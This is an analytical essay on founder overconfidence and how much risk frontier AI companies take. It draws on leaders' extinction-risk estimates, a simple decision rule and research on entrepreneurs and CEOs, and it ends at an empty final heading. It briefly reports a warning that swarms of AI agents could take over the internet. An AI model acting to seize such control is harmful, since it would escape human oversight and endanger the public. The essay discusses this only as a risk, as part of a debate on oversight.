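# Founder overconfidence, world-saving missions and the risks AI companies take

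## Who decides how much risk an AI company takes

A handful of companies, known as frontier AI developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of their leaders say publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, sometimes giving a probability, but they continue to build it. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, described them as fearing a race that they are also trying to win.

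This need not be a contradiction, since a leader may judge that the benefits outweigh the danger, or that someone less careful would build the same thing anyway. But some of these leaders founded their companies, and they say the company exists to make the arrival of powerful AI go well. Founders have a reputation for overrating their chances, and they could use a mission of that size to excuse a great deal, so some people suspect that they accept more risk than they should. Testing that suspicion requires knowing what "more than they should" means and where their judgment is supposed to go wrong.

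OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both run by founder CEOs, meaning chief executives who helped start the company. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Google DeepMind also had a founder CEO until August 2026, when Demis Hassabis became the unit's chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet and is a professional CEO, meaning one the company hired later. Elon Musk started the developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Meta, which trains its own models. How far any of these people can act alone depends on their company's board and voting shares, which vary between companies.

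In the United States, AI companies largely set the level of risk themselves. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in October that Congress had passed no law on the technology and that the standards AI executives had just signed at the White House were voluntary. California does require developers to publish a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, but the developers write these frameworks themselves.

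### What the leaders have said

In the AI industry, a person's "p(doom)" is their stated probability that AI will lead to human extinction or something comparable. These figures reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported these remarks alongside earlier estimates from company heads. Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Musk had put the risk as high as 20%.

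Amodei has since sounded both more hopeful and more alarmed. In the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and expressed deep faith in humanity's ability to prevail. In September, Amodei said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That same weekend, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

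*Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Altman considers a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable and insists that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not. He has not offered a figure of his own.

Jensen Huang, who co-founded and heads Nvidia, plays the danger down. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train large models, so he has a stake in the answer too. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported Huang's view that there is "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and that the people warning of one are irresponsible. According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, Huang's claim was only that there is a 0% chance that AI ends the world by 2030.

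These numbers are not directly comparable. Amodei's 25% is the chance of things going very badly, which is a wider category than the extinction Hubinger estimates. The time horizons also differ. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes that wording but then restates it as a chance that AI destroys us by 2030. Altman's remark to Shontell was also about the end of the decade, so it does not contradict Hubinger's longer-range estimate, although it appears to.

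Shendruk objects that p(doom) has the authority of a statistic without any data behind it. That is fair, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it. Axios makes a similar but milder point, that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. A rough estimate is still informative, though. Axios compares the 10% to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Even if Amodei's 25% is ten times too high, the remaining 2.5% is far more risk than passengers accept from an airline.

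What AI leaders say about risk also changes over time. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late-2024 survey of executives' statements, traced Altman's from 2015, when he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", to 2023, when he said he did not think we would all go extinct. Obsolete attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the companies grew, though it allows that the views may really have changed. In September 2026 Altman was warning of danger again, naming two ways in which AI progress "could go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Public statements are therefore weak evidence of what a leader privately believes. Nor can we tell how worried leaders are from whether they founded their companies.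 In Obsolete's survey Zuckerberg, a founder, had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's hired chief executive, was just as relaxed.

### Appetite, tolerance and perception

Arguments about risk often confuse risk perception, risk appetite and risk tolerance. Risk perception is how large someone believes a risk to be. Risk appetite is how much risk a person or company is willing to take in pursuit of a goal. Risk tolerance is the stated limit they will not exceed. For example, a climber may think a slope has a one in a thousand chance of avalanching (perception), be willing to accept some danger to reach a summit (appetite), and have a rule that she turns back whenever the official avalanche forecast reaches a certain level (tolerance). Two climbers with the same appetite may make different choices if one of them misjudges the chance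 of an avalanche.

Altman has described both his risk appetite and his risk tolerance. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an interview in which Altman showed his appetite by wanting the world to accept "some bad things happening", such as hacks and scams, in return for what AI offers. Altman then drew a line at catastrophic risk, which was the limit of his tolerance.

A limit of this kind works only if leaders judge the risk correctly. "Never take a 10% risk of killing everyone" stops a leader who thinks the risk is 15%, but not one who thinks it is 1%, much less Huang. Altman and Hubinger could have exactly the same tolerance for risk and still disagree about whether to train the next model. Overconfidence matters here because a leader who underestimates the risk can break even a strict limit in good faith.

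### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors, and Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), pulled them apart.

Overestimation is believing that your performance or chance of success is better than it is. Collins writes in *Overconfident about overconfidence* that professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, when the average is closer to 55%.

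Overplacement is wrongly believing that you are better than other people. Collins gives the example that 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. Most drivers could be better than average if a few were terrible, but Moore and Healy point out that most cannot be better than the median driver, the one in the middle of the ranking.

Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. When people answer many questions like "How long is the Nile?" by giving ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

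Someone who makes one of these errors will not necessarily make the others. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate how well they did but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate how well they did but think they did better than others. Their explanation, which does not depend on vanity, is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they rely on what they expected beforehand, especially when guessing about others.

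In a made-up example, a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but the quiz is hard, and she and all her classmates score 2. Her gut feeling about her score is roughly right, but she knows gut feelings can be wrong, so she moves her guess back toward 5 and says 3. She knows even less about her classmates' scores, so she guesses 4 for them, closer still to 5. She has overestimated her own score by a point and wrongly concluded that she did worse than her classmates. If the quiz had been easy and everyone had scored 8, she would have guessed 7 for herself and 6 for the others. Moore and Healy's model gives exactly these guesses if quiz difficulty, differences between students and errors in gut feelings all vary by the same amount.

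Making superhuman AI safe is presumably a hard task. This pattern suggests that the people attempting it will overrate their chances, but it gives little reason to expect them to think they are better at it than their rivals. Yet founders who start a company because they want AI to go well are usually claiming something close to that second belief. However, taking a quiz is very different from running a company, and the students did not volunteer because they thought they would win.

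These errors can also make people too pessimistic. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated unlikely dangers, such as being injured in a terrorist attack. A high p(doom) could be a mistake of that kind. Overprecision was the most persistent of the three errors, and both optimists and pessimists can make it. Taken literally, a 0% chance is as precise as a belief can be, because no later evidence could change it.

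### A simple rule for going ahead

A small calculation shows where these errors enter a decision. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a project succeeds with probability p and then brings a benefit B. Otherwise it fails and causes a loss L. Staying out brings nothing. The expected value of going ahead is pB − (1 − p)L, and this is positive when

p > L / (B + L).

If success brings a benefit of 1 and failure a loss of 4, the chance of success must be at least 0.8 to justify going ahead. A founder whose true chance is 0.7 should stay out, because going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. The same founder could still go ahead in three separate ways.

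| The founder | Chance acted on | Benefit counted | Loss counted | Bar | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything correctly | 0.7 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | Stays out |
| Overrates the chance | 0.85 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | Goes ahead |
| Values the benefit more highly | 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | Goes ahead |
| Bears a quarter of the loss | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Goes ahead |

Inflated belief is a form of overestimation. Overprecision, or being too certain of an estimate, makes it worse because a founder who feels certain of 0.85, and doesn't recognize that it might really be 0.7, has no reason to run more tests first.

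It is harder to judge whether a founder has inflated the stakes, because the founder may be right. If the benefit really is 4, going ahead is worth 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6 and the cautious choice is a mistake. The argument for building dangerous technology in a great cause depends on the founder being right about the stakes.

Founders can take too much risk without any false belief if the losses fall mostly on others. The founder in the last row knows the odds perfectly, so better forecasting would not help. A catastrophe would kill the founder too, but one life is a tiny share of the total loss, so a quarter is, if anything, generous. Altman speaks of what "the world" should accept, but the people who would bear those losses are mostly not the ones deciding.

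Small distortions add up. A founder who counts the benefit at 1.5 needs a chance of success of at least 0.73 to go ahead, and one who bears three quarters of the loss needs at least 0.75. Either would stay out if the chance were 0.7. A founder with both distortions needs only 0.67, and so would go ahead without having made any single large error.

Amodei's 25% chance of disaster was a guess about how AI turns out for the world, not an estimate of the danger that Anthropic adds, so the rule can't use it to judge Anthropic's decision. If it were an estimate of that added danger, p would be 0.75, and going ahead would be worthwhile only if the disaster were less than three times as bad as success is good. With a 10% chance of disaster, the limit would be nine times. Most people would consider extinction much worse than either limit allows, so the rule would seem to count against going ahead.

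The rule also assumes that staying out leaves the world as it was, the assumption AI leaders most often deny. Umoh notes that Amodei's proposals for a slowdown depend on the whole industry coordinating and do not suggest that Anthropic should hold back alone. For the founder whose project is worth −0.5, going ahead is the better choice if a more reckless rival would otherwise build the same thing at −1, and an unselfish founder with accurate beliefs would make that choice. If the rival is actually just as careful, the advantage disappears and the world has one more company in the race. The justification therefore depends on the founder's judgement of being safer than the competition, which is the kind of judgement that overplacement distorts.

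## How far founders overestimate their chances

Researchers have studied founders' judgement almost entirely in ordinary businesses, most of them small. They have asked people starting firms how likely they are to succeed, compared the answers with what happened, and run experiments to learn what raises the estimates. Other researchers think much of founders' apparent overconfidence is not a mistake.

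### What new owners said about their odds

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners and belonged to a small-business association. Nearly half ran retail businesses. About two thirds had started their business, and most of the rest had bought one. They had good reason to judge their prospects carefully, since half had put in $20,000 or more and the typical owner worked at least 60 hours a week.

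Each owner rated the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 to 10 out of 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

| | Their own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds out of 10 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Owners who said 7 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Owners who said 10 | 33% | 11% |

In their two answers, 68% of owners gave their own business better odds than similar ones, 27% gave both the same odds and 5% gave their own worse odds.

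Cooper and colleagues compared these answers with older survival studies, in which 34% to 50% of businesses had closed or changed hands after two years and 50% to 71% after five. They reasoned that a realistic owner would give odds of 5 in 10 at best. That benchmark is too harsh, because those studies count a thriving shop that is sold as a business that did not last. The typical owner in the survey had also been trading for a year already, and so had survived some of the riskiest months.

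The older studies allow a rough correction. In the most favorable, which tracked firms through the Yellow Pages, 66 of every 100 were still there after two years and 50 after five, so a firm that reached its second birthday had about a 76% chance of reaching its fifth. In a less favorable one, by the US Department of Commerce, 54 of every 100 lasted a year and a half and 29 lasted four and a half years, so a firm that survived the first year and a half had about a 54% chance of reaching four and a half. Against these figures, the owners' average forecast of 81% was between 5 and 27 points too high, not more than 30. The survey question also left each owner to decide what "succeeding" meant and by when.

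The third of owners who rated their chances 10 out of 10 are harder to defend. That rating leaves no room for a recession, an illness or a new competitor, and no survival study has found a rate close to it. Some owners may have meant only that they felt very confident, but taken literally, their answers were overprecise as well as optimistic.

Cooper and colleagues also compared the chances owners gave themselves with nine features that earlier studies had linked to success, such as having partners, a college education, experience with similar products and more starting capital. Together the nine accounted for about 1% of the variation in these ratings, and poorly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones. This result does not depend on any survival rate. The earlier studies were few and sometimes disagreed, so a sensible owner might not have given these features much weight.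 Still, an owner with little money and no experience ought to have been noticeably less hopeful than one with plenty of both.

The survey's most important weakness here is its timing. The owners were surveyed after they had committed themselves, so we don't know what they believed when they decided to go into business. Cooper and colleagues suspected that they were exaggerating the merits of a choice they had already made, which psychologists call post-decisional bolstering. If so, the optimism came after the decision and can't have caused it.

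### Forecasts against outcomes

Cassar (2010) used a panel of 386 Americans who were still trying to open a business. At their first interview, they put the chance that it would be operating at 81% on average. Five years later, 48% of them (185) had an operating business, which was 33 points below the average forecast.

Cassar also found that founders who had drawn up projected financial statements made more over-optimistic sales forecasts. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) had already described this kind of error, which they attributed to taking an inside view. Founders who take this view forecast by working through the steps of their own plan, which mostly assume that things go right. The outside view starts from how similar plans usually turned out.

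Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, reanalysed Cassar's numbers and reached a different conclusion. Of the 386 people, 172 never opened a business, nearly all because they gave up, and another 29 opened one but closed it within the five years. So 185 of the 214 businesses that opened, or 86%, were still running. For a founder about to open, a forecast of 81% was, if anything, low.

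Their model explains how founders could know this. Suppose a new business has a chance s of succeeding, and that before opening the founder does some research that gives the right answer with probability q, whether the business is going to succeed or fail. By Bayes' rule, which tells people how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives, the chance of success after good news is

qs / [qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)].

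With s at about 0.59 and q at about 0.82, the formula reproduces the panel. About 55% of founders get good news and open, and 86% of those succeed. After bad news the chance of success is only 24%, so founders sensibly give up. Nobody in the model is overconfident, but an outsider who can't see the research will put the chance of success at 59% for those who open and think they are gambling recklessly.

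The argument shows that high confidence can be justified, but not that it was justified in this group. The 386 people who gave forecasts include the 172 who never opened. Private information should have made some of them hopeful and others doubtful, and the forecasts of well-informed people should average roughly the share who succeed. Theirs averaged 81%, and 48% succeeded. Their forecasts could still have been reasonable if the whole group met with bad luck that nobody could foresee, such as a downturn, or if they assumed they would open and estimated only whether the business would last. In the second case, the right comparison is 86%, the success rate among those who opened. However, Chwolka and Raith note that the panel kept only people who went on answering interviews, who were probably the more successful ones, so the true success rate may have been lower than 48%.

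### Entering a crowded market

We can't tell from forecasts alone why founders are too hopeful. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) used a small laboratory market to test whether one reason is that people overrate their skill compared with their rivals'.

Players decided at the same time, without talking, whether to enter a market that had room for a set number of winners. Staying out cost nothing. Each entrant received a rank, and the top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, with higher ranks getting more. The rest lost $10 each. In a market with room for four, the winners got $20, $15, $10 and $5. If nine players entered, the five losers lost $50 in total, so the entrants as a group broke even. If ten entered, the group lost $10.

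Chance decided players' ranks in some rounds, and their scores on puzzles or trivia questions decided them in others. The prizes and losses were identical, so someone who enjoyed gambling had the same reason to enter both kinds of round. More players entered when skill decided the ranks, so the difference came from what they believed about their own ability.

The players also guessed how many others would enter, and their guesses were fairly accurate. Many seem to have expected that the average entrant would lose money but that they themselves would not.

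The effect grew when Camerer and Lovallo told people, before they signed up, that their winnings would depend on skill. People who thought they were good at trivia volunteered, but didn't allow for everyone else having volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. It is probably the part of the experiment that applies most to real founders, because they choose to start their companies. The best chemist in a town, for example, may do badly if her competitors were also the best in their towns.

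The players risked small sums for an hour or two, and later experiments limit how widely the result applies. Moore and Cain (2007) found that players crowd into contests that look easy and avoid ones that look hard, which fits Moore and Healy's finding that people think they are worse than others at hard tasks. Chwolka and Raith cite laboratory work by Cain and colleagues in which overplacement drove entry more than overestimation did, but point out that real founders can seldom compare themselves with rivals so neatly.

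### Belief in one's own skill

Outside the laboratory, founders do stand out for their self-belief. Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2005), in *I think I can, I think I can*, analysed interviews with more than 40,000 people in 18 countries. Of those starting or running a business, 81% said they had the knowledge, skill and experience to start one, compared with 32% of everyone else. After allowing for age, income, education and several other attitudes, people who believed in their skills were nearly twice as likely to be starting a firm. No other factor made as much difference.

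One would also expect that if founders really were more skilled, so Koellinger and colleagues looked for signs that people's belief in their skills didn't match their ability. Only 11% of people in Japan said they had the skills to start a firm, against about 55% in Hungary and Argentina, and real ability can hardly differ that much. Confidence was almost unrelated to education. People just starting a firm were also more confident than those who had run one for over three and a half years, though the second group had more experience and had shown they could survive.

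This last comparison is the best evidence in the study, because beginners are unlikely to be better at business than survivors. It is still indirect, since beginners may have thought about the question more recently or studied for the task. *How do motivational factors influence entrepreneurs' perception of business opportunities*, which drew on about 460,000 people in 35 countries, found that optimism about future opportunities first rose with the length of a person's experience and then fell. Cooper and colleagues found no change with time in business, but few of the owners they studied had been in business for much more than a year.

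None of these people took a test, so nobody could compare their confidence with their competence. More recently, Van Ewijk (2025), in *You say you can, but can you?*, measured how accurately entrepreneurship students judged their own abilities, and criticised the common practice of using self-belief as a measure of skill. According to SSES's *Overconfidence in Entrepreneurship Students*, a summary of this research, introductory courses can make students more overconfident, especially men, apparently by raising their confidence faster than their ability.

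Other researchers have tried to find out which kind of overconfidence is involved. *Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation* (Vörös, 2020) compares overestimation, overplacement and overprecision using the same international survey programme as Koellinger and colleagues. *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies. It separates the types and examines them across the stages of building a firm. *Governance beyond borders* (Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues, 2025), also a meta-analysis, covers executives in general, not founders.

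### Misjudging risk or liking it

Camerer and Lovallo's chance rounds are one piece of evidence against the idea that people start firms with poor odds because they enjoy risk. If that were the reason, better forecasts would not change their minds. In *Missing the boat or sinking the boat*, Mullins and Forlani (2005) tested the same idea on people who had built companies.

Of the chief executives surveyed at some of America's fastest-growing public companies, 75 gave usable answers. On average, they had founded more than three firms each. They chose among four imaginary ventures, which all had the same expected return and the same chance of beating the target return by the same amount. The ventures differed in how likely they were to miss the target and how much money was at stake if they did.

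| Chance of missing the target | Size of the shortfall | Number who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | 25 |
| 10% | $25 million | 37 |
| 30% | $5 million | 3 |
| 30% | $25 million | 10 |

Most of the founders were cautious about the odds, and 83% picked a venture with the lower chance of loss. But 47 of the 75 were willing to risk a large loss and picked one of the two ventures with $25 million at stake.

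Mullins and Forlani also measured how risky each executive thought the ventures were and how much they generally liked financial risk. Among people who chose a low chance of loss, those who went for the larger stakes saw less risk in the ventures overall, while their general liking for risk made no difference. Among people who chose the larger stakes, liking for risk did distinguish the 10 who accepted a 30% chance of loss from the 37 who did not. For most of these founders, how much they would stake depended on how risky they thought the venture was.

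The evidence is weak in places. The ventures were imaginary, and about one in seven of the executives contacted ended up in the study. The executives were all successful, so founders who liked long shots and went bankrupt would not have been contacted.

For half the sample, Mullins and Forlani varied whose money was at risk. Six of the 19 people told to imagine using investors' money chose a venture with the higher chance of loss, compared with one of the 19 told to imagine using their own. Mullins and Forlani treated the difference as statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that because the groups were so small. A more exact test shows that a difference this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Still, one would expect people to take more risk when they bear only part of a loss.

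A taste for long shots is harder to rule out among inventors. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, studied 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Of those 75, 60% lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. Someone who had backed all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year on average, less than high-risk shares have paid over the long run. A typical inventor could expect to lose money. Some may have known this and gone ahead anyway for the small chance of a very large return. Åstebro's data can't distinguish them from inventors who expected to succeed.

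### When optimism is reasonable

Several economists have argued that founders can look overconfident even when they are reasoning sensibly. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argued that most people can reasonably rate themselves above average. Suppose that 50 of every 100 founders suit their business well and 50 badly, and that nobody knows at the start which they are. In the first year, 45 of the well-suited founders and 20 of the others do well. A founder who has had a good year now has a 45 in 65 chance, about 69%, of belonging to the better half. So 65 of the 100 founders believe, with good reason, that they are probably better than average.

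This can explain why 68% of the owners in the 1985 survey rated their own odds above those of similar businesses. It can't so easily explain why they put their own odds at 8.1 in 10 on average and the others' at 5.9. In the example, the 35 founders who had a bad year have only a 5 in 35 chance of belonging to the better half, and the beliefs of all 100 average exactly 50%. The owners' own odds should likewise have averaged the same as the odds for businesses like theirs. Some of the gap may be justified, since the owners had already lasted a while and "any business like yours" includes those that hadn't. Some may also come from owners who were unsure about similar businesses, since 30% of all the owners gave those businesses exactly 5 in 10, which people tend to say when they have no idea.

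Van den Steen (2004) showed that choosing between options can itself produce optimism. Suppose a founder has three business ideas, each with a true 50% chance of success. Her estimates are honest but imprecise, and each is equally likely to come out at 40% or 60%. She picks the idea with the highest estimate. At least one idea will come out at 60% seven times out of eight, so the estimate for the idea she picks averages 57.5%. On average, she overestimates her chances by 7.5 points without any vanity or wishful thinking. The same thing happens across people. If a thousand people consider the same idea and only the ten most hopeful pursue it, those ten will be too hopeful even if the thousand were right on average.

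Van den Steen's argument changes who is to blame, but the founder is still wrong about the odds, and a business or safety decision that depends on them will still go wrong. Telling her to be humble would not help much, because she isn't vain. She would do better to lower her estimate for whichever option she likes best, or to ask people who turned the idea down why they did.

Manso (2016) treats starting a firm as an experiment, which is the best answer to the complaint that most new businesses close. By the rule in the previous section, going ahead is worthwhile when p > L / (B + L). A business with a 30% chance of success, a benefit of 1 and a loss of 0.6 doesn't qualify, because it would need a 37.5% chance. But if the founder can run a trial that shows whether the idea works, and quit with a loss of only 0.1 if it doesn't, the required chance falls to about 9% and going ahead is worth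 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.23 on average. All such founders would be right to try, even though seven in ten would close. Cassar's panel fits this fairly well, since 168 of the 386 gave up before opening. A founder may also count other things as part of the return. Mattingly and Kushev (2016), in *Most New Businesses Fail, but Mine Won’t…Right?*, studied 1,185 entrepreneurs and found that their confidence and effort rose with the gap between what they thought the opportunity was worth and what they would have to give up for it. They took this as a sign that founders may think more rationally than they appear to, although the opportunity's worth was also the founder's own estimate.

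Manso's argument depends on founders stopping when the news is bad, and many don't. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, followed inventors who had received reliable expert advice to drop their projects. Afterwards, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and people who had already spent more went on to spend more, although past spending is no reason to continue. The inventors were more overconfident in their own judgement than the general population, but this overconfidence made no difference. Adomdza's thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, studied inventors who had sought advice from a Canadian evaluation agency. It examined another possible reason for carrying on, the illusion of control, which is the belief that one can influence results that are outside one's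 control.

Optimism and overconfidence in one's judgement therefore do different kinds of harm. The inventors who carried on were optimistic and had already put a lot in, but they were not especially confident in their judgement. Some will have been right to ignore the experts, since the six inventions that returned more than 1,400% would also have seemed unlikely to succeed. But half carried on, which is too many for them all to have been exceptions.

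### From shop owners to AI founders

The 1985 owners were guessing whether their businesses would last, and OpenAI and Anthropic have long since done so. Their founders also sound nothing like someone who rates the odds at 10 out of 10. Amodei's 25% chance of disaster is a gloomier forecast than about 72% of the owners gave, and it is about the world, not about Anthropic. The estimates from Cassar's founders were 33 points too high, but that doesn't justify subtracting 33 points from an AI founder's estimate.

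The findings on how owners compare themselves with rivals apply best to AI founders. Only 5% of the owners thought their business had worse odds than others like it. A founder who starts an AI company because the existing ones seem careless is making the same sort of comparison, and has chosen to compete, as Camerer and Lovallo's trivia players did. The other founders of such companies may have had the same reason. Some founder will be right, but confidence alone doesn't show which one.

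Ordinary founders also find out they were wrong when customers don't come or the money runs out, and those who stay in business for years tend to be less sure of themselves than beginners. No founder has years of experience with superhuman AI, so nobody's confidence in controlling it has been checked by experience in this way. AI founders do have advantages that shop owners lack, including technical staff who can test a model before release, but those tests can miss some failures.

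The usual argument for tolerating overconfident founders does not transfer well to AI companies either. Koellinger and colleagues discuss a theory by Bernardo and Welch (2001) in which overconfident people benefit society by trying things that more cautious people would not. They bear the losses themselves, and everyone learns from the result. Manso's argument similarly depends on being able to walk away from a failure without large losses. Both arguments work for a restaurant and for most software, and could work for an AI product that nobody wants, but they fail when a mistake spreads beyond the company and cannot be reversed.

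None of this proves that any particular AI founder is overconfident. Chwolka and Raith point out that even if overconfidence makes people more likely to start firms, most founders may not be overconfident. If a fifth of people are overconfident and they start firms at twice the rate of everyone else, only a third of founders will be overconfident. An investor or regulator who knows nothing else about a founder should be somewhat more suspicious of them than of a random member of the public, and should want to see how the founder reached their estimate.

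Cooper and colleagues advised new owners to get to know outsiders, such as board members and accountants, who could judge the business with more detachment. That is sensible advice for AI founders too, but it has clear limits. The inventors sought an outside opinion, got a reliable one, and in half of cases kept working anyway.

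## What overconfident chief executives do, and why they get the job

Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared the two groups between 2008 and 2012 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies. They found that the founders were more overconfident, even though founders who still run a large company have had years of results to learn from and boards can replace the ones who fail to adapt. These founders resemble Altman and Amodei more closely than people who own a single shop do.

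### Four signs of overconfidence

Nobody can read a chief executive's mind, so Lee and colleagues used four indirect measures.

| Measure | Founder CEOs, compared with professional CEOs | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tweets | Used substantially fewer negative words | They are selling the company |
| Calls with investors about earnings | Used more optimistic language | They are selling the company |
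| Forecasts of company earnings | Were more likely to forecast too much | They are selling the company |
| Stock options | Behaved as if the shares were worth more than their price | They know the shares are cheap |

Founders scored as more optimistic on all four measures, and differences in company performance did not seem to explain their tone. Tweets are the weakest evidence, since CEOs are expected to sound cheerful. Forecasts are better because anyone can compare them with the earnings that followed. Options are useful because the CEO's own money is at stake.

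A stock option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If the fixed price is $10 and the share trades at $14, a CEO can use the option and sell the share for a $4 gain, or wait in case the price rises further. An outside investor with many holdings might sensibly wait. But a CEO's salary, reputation and much of their wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious CEO would take the $4 and invest it elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate, the economists who introduced this measure, classed CEOs as overconfident if they kept an option into its final year when the share price was at least 40% above the fixed price, as it is in this example.

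Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, list other reasons why CEOs may wait to exercise their options. They may want to put off paying tax, have hedged their holding with another trade, know that the shares are undervalued, or work under board rules that forbid cashing in. The researchers also used a consulting firm's assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs, based on four-hour interviews. Of the 67 candidates who later ran public companies, nine held options into the last year before expiry. Those nine had scored lower on general ability, analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism, weaknesses that psychologists associate with overconfidence. This supports treating late exercise as a sign of overconfidence, but nine people are very few, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself.

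How many chief executives count as overconfident also depends on where researchers draw the line. Nine out of 67 is 13%, but research described by the University of Iowa, based on both options and press coverage, classified between 36% and 51% of about 3,300 chief executives as overconfident in any one year. A label that fits up to half of the chief executives in a study can't mean that each of them is reckless, so it is more useful for comparing groups than for judging one person.

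### Investment, acquisitions and loans

Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, reasoned that an overconfident CEO, who overrates the company's projects, will also think that investors undervalue the company, and so will see issuing new shares as selling them for too little. Such a CEO should invest too much when the company has plenty of cash and too little when it would have to raise money from outside. Among Forbes 500 companies, they found that investment did follow cash more closely under overconfident CEOs. Overconfident CEOs also cut investment more than others did after credit became scarce in 2007, according to Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a review of research on executives' biases.

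The large AI developers don't seem to fit this pattern well, since they have raised enormous sums from outsiders. If their founders are overconfident, they may have accepted outside money because their investors are just as hopeful.

Acquisitions show more plainly what overconfidence can cost shareholders. In a lecture for Gresham College, Edmans (2021) described Malmendier and Tate's later finding that overconfident CEOs were 65% more likely to buy other companies. The gap was wider for deals that took the company into a new line of business and that it could pay for without raising money. Edmans reports that share prices fell by an average of 0.9% when an overconfident CEO announced a deal, against 0.12% for other CEOs. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million. Share prices only show what investors expected of the deals, but investors had no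 obvious reason to react more harshly to these CEOs unless their deals looked worse.

*Overconfident CEOs are more likely to get sued* (2018) reports that Suman Banerjee and colleagues also found overconfident CEOs to be 33% more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit. *Do overconfident CEOs face a disadvantage in the managerial job market?* (Ding, 2023), a thesis that surveys this research, explains that these CEOs get into trouble by making overly optimistic public statements and holding back bad news because they believe the problem will soon go away. This could easily happen at an AI developer, where a founder who is sure that the next version will fix a model's dangerous behaviour may see little point in reporting it.

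Banerjee's team found that being sued led overconfident CEOs to take less risk. Ordinary mistakes don't have the same effect, because they are easier to explain away than a lawsuit. Research described in INSEAD Knowledge found that when CEOs' earnings forecasts proved wrong, the more overconfident ones took less notice of the error when making their next forecast.

Banks resemble AI developers in that their failures harm people who never dealt with them. Ho and colleagues (2016) studied banks from 1994 to 2009, a period that included several financial crises. Before a crisis, banks with overconfident CEOs were more likely than others to loosen their lending standards and borrow more. During the crisis, they generally had larger increases in loan defaults and larger falls in share price, and they were more likely to fail or lose their CEO. Loose lending can look profitable for years, so the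 banks' earlier results would not necessarily have revealed the danger.

These studies concern overconfident CEOs in general. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* (2016), which used a large survey of Chinese chief executives, compares founders with hired CEOs directly. Founders took more risk, and the gap was wider when their business environment was more uncertain, more complex and poorer in resources. AI development is uncertain and complex, which would widen the gap, but the leading companies are rich in resources, which would narrow it. The gap was also narrower when the CEO chaired the board, although one might expect more powerful founders to take more risk. The researchers attribute the extra risk to overconfidence, but founders differ from hired managers in other ways that might also explain it.

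### What companies gain

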